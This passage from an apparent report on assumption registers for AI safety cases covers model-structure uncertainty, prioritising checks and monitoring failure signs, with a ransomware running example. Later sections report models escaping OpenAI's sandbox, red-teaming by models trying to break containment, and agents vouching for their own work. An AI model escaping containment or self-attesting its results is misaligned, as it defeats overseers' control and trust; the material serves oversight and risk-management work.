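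Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong each one is. The same mistake would be easy to make in a safety case that lists an AI system's safeguards. Five independent safeguards that each fail half the time would all fail together about 3% of the time, which is about 30 times as often as a single safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts. A reviewer who only reads the list would probably prefer the five safeguards to the one.

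People also find it hard to judge which inputs matter. *How modelers model* describes an exercise in which modellers received data in five stages, on matters such as fertiliser, irrigation and soil. They judged the importance of each input inconsistently from one stage to the next, and for some inputs their judgements depended on how long they had worked in the field. An analyst with a formula and a range for each input can instead calculate how much each one matters. The six teams in the ASSURANCE project, who calculated accident frequencies, largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, even when their estimates differed by a factor of thousands. A developer can therefore often rely more on a model's ranking than on its numbers, provided that the model has the right parts.

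### Modellers' choices and parameter ranges

Unlike the ASSURANCE teams, Linkov and Burmistrov (2003) separated the effect of modellers' choices from ordinary uncertainty about the numbers. Their paper, *Model Uncertainty and Choices Made by Modelers*, did this for models of how radioactive substances get into fruit, using results from an International Atomic Energy Agency working group. The group worked from 1997 to 2000, compared its models with each other in two studies and tested models in a third (*Modelling the transfer of radionuclides to fruit*).

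The modellers' first predictions differed by up to seven orders of magnitude where the description of the problem was unclear. The predictions came closer only after the modellers had met several times to discuss specific assumptions, and the final ones still differed by one to three orders of magnitude, depending on the problem. A Monte Carlo analysis suggested that uncertainty about the parameters may have contributed a little over one order of magnitude. So in the worst case, the modellers' interpretation of the problem mattered far more than the values they put into their models. Some of the later agreement may have come from modellers copying each other, which a comparison between models can't detect.

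Modellers given the same clear problem can also choose different structures. In 2000, the County of Copenhagen asked five well-regarded consulting firms which parts of a 175 km² area were most vulnerable to groundwater pollution. The firms had the same data but produced very different maps (Refsgaard, van der Sluijs and colleagues, 2010, *Uncertainty analysis in model-based water management*). They also disagreed about basic figures such as average rainfall, but the maps differed mainly because each firm had its own idea of how pollution reaches the groundwater. A water authority normally hires only one firm, so it would have seen one map, perhaps with a careful analysis of the parameters, and had no reason to suspect that the other four firms would have drawn it differently.

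In *Model uncertainty*, Højberg and Refsgaard (2005) tested whether a parameter analysis can make up for a doubtful model structure. They built three groundwater models of one area of Denmark, each based on a different interpretation of its geology. They calibrated each model by adjusting its parameters until its results matched measured water levels and stream flows, and then ran a Monte Carlo simulation of it.

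All three models predicted water levels equally well. Refsgaard (2007), in *Hydrological Modelling and River Basin Management*, adds that he and Højberg got dramatically different predictions from them for the water's flow direction and travel time. The models' uncertainty ranges overlapped much less for travel times than for water levels. Someone who had built only one model would have reported a range for the travel time without knowing that the other two gave quite different ranges.

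Calibration can hide this problem, because a modeller can make a model with the wrong structure fit the measurements by giving its parameters slightly wrong values. Refsgaard warns that this leads people to underestimate structural uncertainty. The model then gives wrong results when someone uses it to predict something it wasn't calibrated to. *The importance of alternative conceptual models for simulation of concentrations* reports the same pattern in another comparison, where the models gave closely matching water levels but different ages for the water.

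The developer in the running example has the same difficulty. One formula keeps the number of attacks fixed, and the other lets it grow after the release. Both fit last year's records perfectly because the model had not yet been released.

Structure doesn't always matter this much. In another study, Refsgaard and his colleagues compared three models of river flow in Zimbabwe, from a simple one to one that used detailed data on soil and vegetation. Experienced teams ran each model on three river basins, and the results were surprisingly similar. With one to three years of flow measurements for calibration, the simple model was good enough. Unlike in the Danish case, the modellers had measurements of the quantity they wanted to predict. A developer may be in the same position when it predicts how many alerts its monitoring staff will get next month, if little else changes, but it is not when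 it predicts how criminals will respond to a new ability.

### When experts agree and are wrong

So far, the comparisons favour asking people about the structure. But people can agree on the wrong structure, and the ASSURANCE project shows how their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. In the first round, four of the six teams assumed that the plant's feeding pipe was between 850 and 1,000 metres long. The coordinators then told every team to consider a 10-metre section. Every team's second estimate of the frequency of a major leak was below the lowest estimate from the first round. The coordinators had good reason to fix the length, because the original question was ambiguous. But if a planner needed to know about leaks anywhere along the pipe, the second-round estimates would be much too low.

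Experts can also be overconfident in their own estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team gave a best estimate and an error range. The ranges were much narrower than the spread of best estimates between teams, so they could not all have contained the true value. Some teams must have been overconfident, as were the epidemiologists and ecologists who tried the four-part question.

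A whole profession can make the same mistake. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks sold investments that each bundled as many as 2,000 mortgages. Saltelli and colleagues recount that a popular formula for pricing these investments relied on an estimate of how likely two borrowers were to default together. Analysts based this estimate on a short period when house prices were rising and few people defaulted, and the formula became useless when prices fell. Saltelli and colleagues also quote the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote that the standard macroeconomic models did not predict the crisis and then underestimated its effects.

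A simulation cannot catch this kind of error, because its ranges come from the same experts or the same years of data. In the running example, ten years of attack records instead of one would have given the threat intelligence team a more precise average without showing what criminals would do with the new model. A panel drawn entirely from that team might also have agreed that the number would stay about the same. The panel and the simulation would then both have supported the wrong answer. Similarly, nobody involved with the Nimrod questioned whether the aircraft was safe.

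### What the AI studies have compared

The evidence is thinner for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that the use of established risk analysis on the most capable models "remains comparatively limited". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published attempts to estimate AI risks and found that most only measure what a model can do, which is just one input to a risk estimate. Such work often leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and exactly how the harm occurs. It also tends to ignore how one event changes the probability of another.

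The developer's first formula had this fault because it included the model's effect on the success rate, which testers can measure, but left out its effect on the criminals' decisions. Touzet and colleagues recommend that analysts describe the whole path from the AI system to the harm before putting numbers on it, and that they use the resulting risk model to provide evidence for the safety case.

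SaferAI's studies combined the two methods, but mostly used experts to supply numbers for a formula that the researchers had already chosen. The split between the two groups in the pilot study suggests that structural disagreement matters for AI too. The ransomware study compared numbers from human experts and a language model within one formula. The RobotCorp trial and the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case instead used judgement to question the structure of an argument.

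None of these studies directly compared the two methods on the same safety case. To do this, researchers could plant known errors of each type in a safety case, give one team a simulation and another a set of interviews, and count what each team found. They would also need a third team that used both methods, because the methods may help each other, as they did in the running example.

### Which method to use first

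The comparisons suggest a rule. For completeness and structural assumptions, a developer should start with people, and for parameter assumptions with a calculation.

| Type of assumption | Start with | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Separate interviews and outside reviewers | Add whatever they find to the model, and keep a safety margin and monitoring for the rest |
| Structural | Experts who describe rival formulas | Simulate each formula and report the results separately |
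| Parameter | A simulation with rough ranges | Measure the numbers that matter most, or ask experts about them in detail |

In practice, the developer would work in this order:

1. Ask each expert alone what could cause the harm and what depends on what, before showing them a formula.
2. Write a formula for each serious alternative.
3. Run each formula with rough ranges to see whether the claim could fail, and which numbers decide it.
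4. Spend the time for careful elicitation, and the money for new data, on those few numbers.
5. Show the results to the experts and ask whether anything surprises them.

The fifth step matters because a result can remind people of something they had not mentioned. An expert who hears that the added loss is almost certainly below $9 million may object at once, even if she had no comments on the formula.

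Refsgaard's table of methods fits this division. It lists Monte Carlo analysis only for uncertainty that people can express as probabilities, and expert elicitation for nearly every kind. It includes using several models for uncertainty about a model's structure. The full order of steps is still a proposal, because none of the studies has tested all of it.

Reporting the formulas separately is important because nobody knows how likely each one is to be right. The 40% chance of exceeding the limit in the running example depends on one analyst's probabilities. A reviewer learns more from the separate figures of 3.6%, 67% and 89%, which show that the decision depends almost entirely on whether attacks increase. A developer with plenty of data on the quantity it wants to predict, collected under the conditions in which it will use the system, can test the formulas against that data and may need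 only one.

The number of formulas can become unmanageable. Ten structural questions with two possible answers each would produce 1,024. A quick calculation like the one that gave 167 attacks can show which questions could change the decision, so the developer can skip the others.

More seriously, somebody has to sort the assumptions by type before applying the rule, and the dangerous ones may look harmless. "There are 100 attacks a year" looks like a parameter assumption, so under the rule it would have gone into the simulation, which would have varied the number without revealing the problem with the assumption. The length of the ammonia plant's pipe also looked like a parameter, but the teams really disagreed about which accident they were analysing. The people who do the sorting are also likely to overlook the same things as the people who wrote the formula.

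The developer can reduce this risk by asking whether each number would be the same if the model were not released. This question would have made the threat intelligence team think about its 100 attacks. But only someone who already knows about this kind of mistake can write the question, and it would not have helped the teams at the ammonia plant.

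## Ranking, recording and tracking the assumptions

In the running example, the interviews, outside reviews and simulations have produced more assumptions than the developer can check before the release. The developer has to decide which to examine first. It also needs to record the ones it accepts, because some may become false once people are using the model.

### Scoring how well founded an assumption is

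In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a fuller way of writing down the numbers that governments use to make policy. They called it NUSAP, after the five parts of each entry, which Saltelli and colleagues describe. For the loss per successful attack, an entry might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 1 |
| Unit | Million dollars per successful attack |
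| Spread | 0.33 to 3 |
| Assessment | The head of economics is 75% confident in this range |
| Pedigree | One insurer's records, which stop at $3 million |

The spread and the pedigree are separate because a narrow range can come from a poor source. A team might be sure, from a single newspaper article, that there were between 95 and 105 attacks last year.

Experts score the pedigree on a five-point scale against several criteria. Saltelli and colleagues use the example of the average temperature of the northern hemisphere in the year 1300, which researchers might infer from tree rings. The experts would ask:

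- how well the thing measured (the rings) stands for the thing of interest (the temperature)
- whether the data are a large sample of direct measurements, crude speculation or something in between
- whether the method follows the best available practice
- whether anyone has compared the result with independent measurements.

PBL, the Dutch environmental agency, has made NUSAP part of its guidance on uncertainty. For AI safety cases it is only a proposal. The teams in the running example might score four of their assumptions as follows, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best):

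| Assumption | Proxy | Data | Method | Validation | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There were 100 attacks last year | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | There were 500 |
| A successful attack costs $1 million on average | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | It costs $5 million |
| The model raises the success rate by a fifth | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | It doubles the rate |
| The release does not change the number of attacks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Attacks rise to 167 a year |

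The last column gives each assumption's break-even value, at which the added loss reaches the $10 million limit while everything else stays at its best estimate. Attacks already cost $10 million, so the limit allows a total loss of $20 million. The break-even number of attacks after the release is therefore $20 million ÷ (0.12 × $1 million), or about 167 a year.

"There are 100 attacks a year" therefore contains two assumptions. The count of last year's attacks is well founded, and it would have to be five times too low to break the claim. The only evidence for the forecast that the number will stay the same is that attacks did not increase after the company released a weaker model, and growth of two thirds would break the claim. The forecast is the weakest and most influential assumption in the table, so the developer should examine it first.

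In the Dutch study of power lines and childhood leukaemia, the experts ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result and then scored their pedigree. The most influential assumptions were also the weakest, with the lowest pedigree scores. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. If they don't, the number of extra cases is zero. Another of the top five was that a child's average exposure over a long period causes the harm. If short peaks cause it instead, the calculation used the wrong measure of exposure.

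An average of the scores can hide a serious weakness. In the table above, the loss per attack and the rise in the success rate both average 2, but the second has a zero for validation because nobody has compared the practice networks with real ones. The developer should therefore keep the separate scores, which also help in deciding what to do next.

### Adding likelihood and effort

A ranking by weakness and influence leaves out how long each check would take. Barrett and colleagues include this in their advice on the order in which to resolve defeaters. They treat a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it, so the developer eventually has to resolve all the defeaters. But the order determines how soon the developer finds out if the release can't go ahead and, if people are already using the system, how long they remain exposed to a flaw.

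| Factor | Which defeaters to examine first |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Those most likely to prove right |
| Effort | Those that take the least work |
| Consequences for the design | Those that would force the largest changes, since changes can make earlier checks worthless |
| Kind of element | Those that challenge a step in the reasoning |
| Impact on confidence | Those whose refutation would raise confidence in the top claim the most |
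| Position | Those nearest the top of the argument |
| Availability | Those that need scarce experts or equipment, whenever these are free |

These factors often conflict. Suppose the developer has two doubts, either of which would stop the release if it proved right. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the average loss is above $5 million, and could find out in half a week by asking other insurers. It also thinks there is a 40% chance that the testers missed a dangerous ability, but another team would need four weeks to check.

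- If it checks the loss first, it spends half a week and has a 90% chance of needing another four. The average is 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1 weeks.
- If it checks the ability first, it spends four weeks and has a 60% chance of needing another half. The average is 4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 4.3 weeks.

The quick check should come first even though it is four times less likely to find a problem. When one team makes the checks in turn and the doubts are independent, the best order starts with the check that has the highest likelihood of finding a problem per week of work. This is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 for the loss and 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1 for the ability. If two weeks of interviews with police investigators could settle the doubt about the number of attacks, they would come before both, because the analyst sees a 50% chance that attacks will at least double, which gives 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25.

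To measure impact on confidence, Barrett and colleagues calculate the confidence in the top claim before and after refuting a defeater. In their hacking illustration, the overall confidence was about 22%, from 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for shutdown. If more work could raise any one of these to 90%, the overall confidence would become:

- 41% after improving detection
- 35% after improving the shutdown
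- 24% after improving the revision.

Work on detection would help most. But a developer that wants to raise its confidence quickly may start with the defeaters it expects to refute easily and put off the one that could stop the release. Its confidence figure would then rise for weeks before it found the flaw. A developer under pressure to launch should give more weight to a defeater's likelihood than to its impact on confidence, since finding a fatal flaw early saves the most time.

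Barrett and colleagues also assume that the defeaters are independent. If several depend on the same assumption, such as that testing brought out the model's full ability, it makes sense to treat them as a single item and examine it early.

### Three entries in the register

An assumption register is the maintained list of assumptions, with the source, importance, owner and failure sign of each. It starts from the merged list that the interviewer made. Three of the entries in the running example might be:

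| Field | Number of attacks | Model's ability | Loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The release does not change the number of attacks | Testing brought out the model's full ability | A successful attack costs $1 million on average |
| Type | Structural | Completeness | Parameter |
| Source | The author's formula | The evaluation team's report | One insurer's records |
| What depends on it | The calculation | All three arguments | The calculation |
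| Weakest point | The only evidence is one release of a weaker model | No other team has tried | The insurer never pays more than $3 million |
| Break-even value | 167 attacks a year | 60 of 100 practice break-ins | $5 million |
| Warning level | 33 attacks in a quarter, or 17 in a month | 45 of 100 practice break-ins | $2.5 million |
| Where the sign would appear | Monthly incident reports | Tests by another team every three months | Two other insurers' claims every six months |
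| Owner | Head of threat intelligence | Head of model evaluation | Head of economics |
| Action | Within two weeks, limit hacking tasks to approved customers | Recalculate, rebuild the monitoring filter and review all three arguments | Recalculate and inform whoever approved the release |

The starting point for the model's ability is the evaluation team's result of 36 break-ins with the model and 30 without it. If another team managed 60 with the model, the model would double the success rate, and the claim would fail. If that team managed 45, the success rate would rise by half, to 15%, and the added loss would be $5 million, which would leave time to respond.

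The owner does not have to be the person who made the assumption. The author of the safety case made the assumption about the number of attacks but cannot check whether it still holds, whereas the head of threat intelligence receives the incident reports. She also needs the authority to start the action herself. If she can only ask for a meeting, the two weeks may pass before anyone limits what the model will do.

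### Where to set the warning level

The warning level for attacks must be below 167 because other numbers may be worse than expected too. This table gives the break-even number of attacks for several success rates and average losses:

| Success rate with the model | $1 million per success | $2 million per success | $3 million per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 167 | 125 | 111 |
| 14% | 143 | 107 | 95 |
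| 16% | 125 | 94 | 83 |

When the figure is below 100, the claim fails even if the number of attacks never rises. The owners of the three entries should therefore tell each other when their figures change, because a higher loss per attack lowers the number of attacks the developer can tolerate.

The count also varies by chance. At 100 attacks a year, the threat intelligence team should expect 25 in a quarter. If attacks happen independently, there is about a 7% chance of 33 or more in a quarter, which would cause a false alarm roughly once every three and a half years. At 167 attacks a year, the team should expect about 42 in a quarter, with about a 7% chance of fewer than 33, and so no warning. A higher warning level would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real increases. Real attacks often come in campaigns, so the counts will vary more than this, and the developer should check the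 warning level against past records.

The monthly level of 17 attacks is meant to detect sudden jumps. At the old rate, a month would reach that level by chance only about once in 15 years. If attacks tripled, 96% of months would reach it.

Both levels assume that victims keep reporting the same share of attacks. If attacks rose from 100 to 167 a year while reporting fell by 40%, the team would still count 100. The register also needs an entry for this assumption, with an owner who can compare the reports with another source, such as payments to known ransom accounts.

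### Noticing that an assumption has failed

Many of the entries will need checking long after the release. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) considers how organisations can manage AI agents that nobody fully understands. He accepts that this partial understanding is permanent and sets six conditions for making it accountable. People must state its scope and assumptions, support it with evidence others can inspect, assign responsibility for it, record what remains unknown, put it in a form people can act on, and keep it up to date.

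The last condition is hard to meet for AI. Dykstra lists many changes that can invalidate a well-supported claim, including a new model version, a different prompt, an updated software component and a new attack method. AI agents make some of these changes themselves, faster than people can review them. In one of his examples, an AI coding agent repairs a security flaw on the assumption that another part of the program filters out dangerous input. If somebody later changes that part, the repair may stop working even though its own code is unchanged.

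A developer can link the register to its procedure for approving changes. Anyone who wants to change the model's instructions would then see which assumptions depend on them and have to ask the owners of those assumptions first. The link doesn't help with changes outside the company, such as the appearance of a new criminal group. To notice those, the owners need the signs that an assumption has failed.

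Dykstra proposes two ways to measure whether such arrangements work. Evidence linkage is how well claims connect to evidence that people can inspect. Invalidation latency is the delay between an assumption becoming false and the system detecting it. A developer can measure this delay by making an assumption false on purpose, or pretending to, and timing the response.

For instance, the monitoring argument in the running example assumes that staff act on every alert within a day. A tester could send a realistic false alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If the first response comes 63 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday, the assumption was already false. In another test, the head of threat intelligence could add invented attacks to a month's reports and time how long it takes anyone to contact the deployment manager.

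The developer can also calculate how much delay it can afford. If attacks triple to 300 a year, the added loss is $26 million a year, or $0.5 million a week, and it reaches the limit after 20 weeks. Suppose the team needs four weeks to collect the reports for a period and two more to limit the model's use:

| Warning based on | Counting | Collecting and acting | Total delay | Added loss by then |
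|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly count | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | 19 weeks | $9.5 million |
| Monthly count | About 4 weeks | 6 weeks | About 10 weeks | About $5 million |

With only the quarterly count, the developer would have one week to spare. Even that margin depends on the added loss ending as soon as the developer limits the model's use, which would not happen if criminals had stolen a copy.

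The response can be gradual. Dykstra suggests giving an AI system less authority as the evidence weakens or the assumptions become less certain. For example, a developer could at first require human approval for hacking tasks, and withdraw the model only if attacks kept rising. Dykstra also warns against letting an agent control the evidence about its own actions. If the same agent writes a repair, tests it, summarises the results and declares them sufficient, the result is only "a polished form of self-attestation". A company that uses an AI agent to keep its register up to date would have the same problem.

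Dykstra argues from three examples, including a security agent and an insulin pump update, and the measures he describes are proposals. He acknowledges that a register of unknowns is incomplete. The register can help people respond faster to a surprise, but it doesn't prevent one.

### When OpenAI stopped relying on one safeguard

In July 2026, OpenAI had a serious security incident involving its own AI models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That November, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Sandboxing means running a model in an environment that limits what it can reach. Many decisions, such as which experiments to run and how closely to watch them, can depend on the assumption that the sandbox will contain the model.

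When such an assumption fails, the company has to find everything that relied on it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused the research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload before letting it resume, and a significant number were still paused in August. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A register that records what depends on each assumption could give a company a list to start from, though it would not have prevented the incident.

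OpenAI now uses defence in depth, relying mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. After release, the model's own good behaviour and the product's built-in controls matter more. An assumption can therefore be minor at one stage and critical at the next, so the developer should re-rank the assumptions in the register before each stage. OpenAI requires a safety review at those points, which would be a natural time to re-rank them.

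Some of OpenAI's other measures resemble the fields of a register. On 7 August it determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The first 30 minutes start only when the monitoring has noticed something, so the target does not limit the delay for problems that the monitoring misses. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

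To find those, OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment. These attempts are meant to invalidate an assumption, and they become harder to withstand as the models improve. The new arrangements are assumptions too, and in late September OpenAI paused training again after another escape, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026).

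### What developers publish and what the rules require

Outsiders can rarely see a company's assumptions, but most leading developers publish a framework that explains how they manage severe risks. In December 2025, SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. SaferAI judged what companies had promised in writing, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

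Several of the gaps would make a register hard to use. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. In the running example, the break-even value of 167 attacks depends on the developer's stated limit of $10 million, and nobody could calculate it from the word "severe". Ownership was also weak, with a median score of zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened their commitments without publishing a record of the changes, which makes it difficult to tell whether the changes were justified.

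The law increasingly relies on these frameworks. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which it gives its framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

The EU rules also require companies to keep their reports current. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if connecting the model to other systems increases the risk. Those two changes are sensible failure signs for any model, but a developer also needs more specific ones for its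 own claims. If attacks tripled in the running example, the added loss would reach $13 million after six months, so a developer that waited for the scheduled review would already have exceeded its limit.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

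OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI cover several fields of an assumptions register. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The company should also be able to trace where it had used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade other models, so that it could undo the effects.

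The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's training guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal uses. A developer that divides its documents this way should still keep a single register of assumptions, because an assumption about training, such as which texts were filtered out, can support a claim about the released model.

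Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. But he doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about the habit of listing items. His worry applies to registers too, because a list covers only what its writers thought of, and a developer that has dealt with every entry may believe it has dealt with every risk.

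### How to tell whether a register is only paperwork

Dykstra warns that accepting risks can become a ritual in which organisations sign a risk register without knowing what uncertainty they are accepting or what would change their assessment. Something similar happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

A reviewer can look for several signs of this:

- The company has updated the model four times since the release, but no entry has changed.
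- The failure signs are impossible to observe, such as "the risk becomes unacceptable".
- The warning level is the same as the break-even value, so nobody would act until the claim had already failed.
- The owner is a department, or a person who could not carry out the action.
- Every assumption has a high pedigree score.

None of these is conclusive. A register may have few updates because little has changed, and a company can make one look active by putting new dates on old entries. The reviewer can learn more by picking three entries at random and asking each owner for the latest figure and the level at which they would act. An owner who has to look up what the entry is about is not monitoring it. The reviewer can also ask for an example of a decision that the register changed.

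A surprise test, such as the false alert on a Friday evening, is harder to fake than a document. An embedded assessor could arrange one without warning the staff, while an outside reviewer would need the company's help.

Registers also fail when people are penalised for honesty. Dykstra observes that security workers have often been rewarded for appearing certain, and some may resist a document that draws attention to what they don't know. OpenAI's proposal to include the safety case in performance reviews could make managers take it seriously, but could also lead them to report fewer weak assumptions. Managers could avoid this by judging owners on how quickly they report a failed assumption rather than on how few of their assumptions fail.

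Nobody can closely watch a register of 200 entries. The developer in the running example could keep the full list for reference and assign owners and warning levels only to the dozen or so assumptions that could break the claim.
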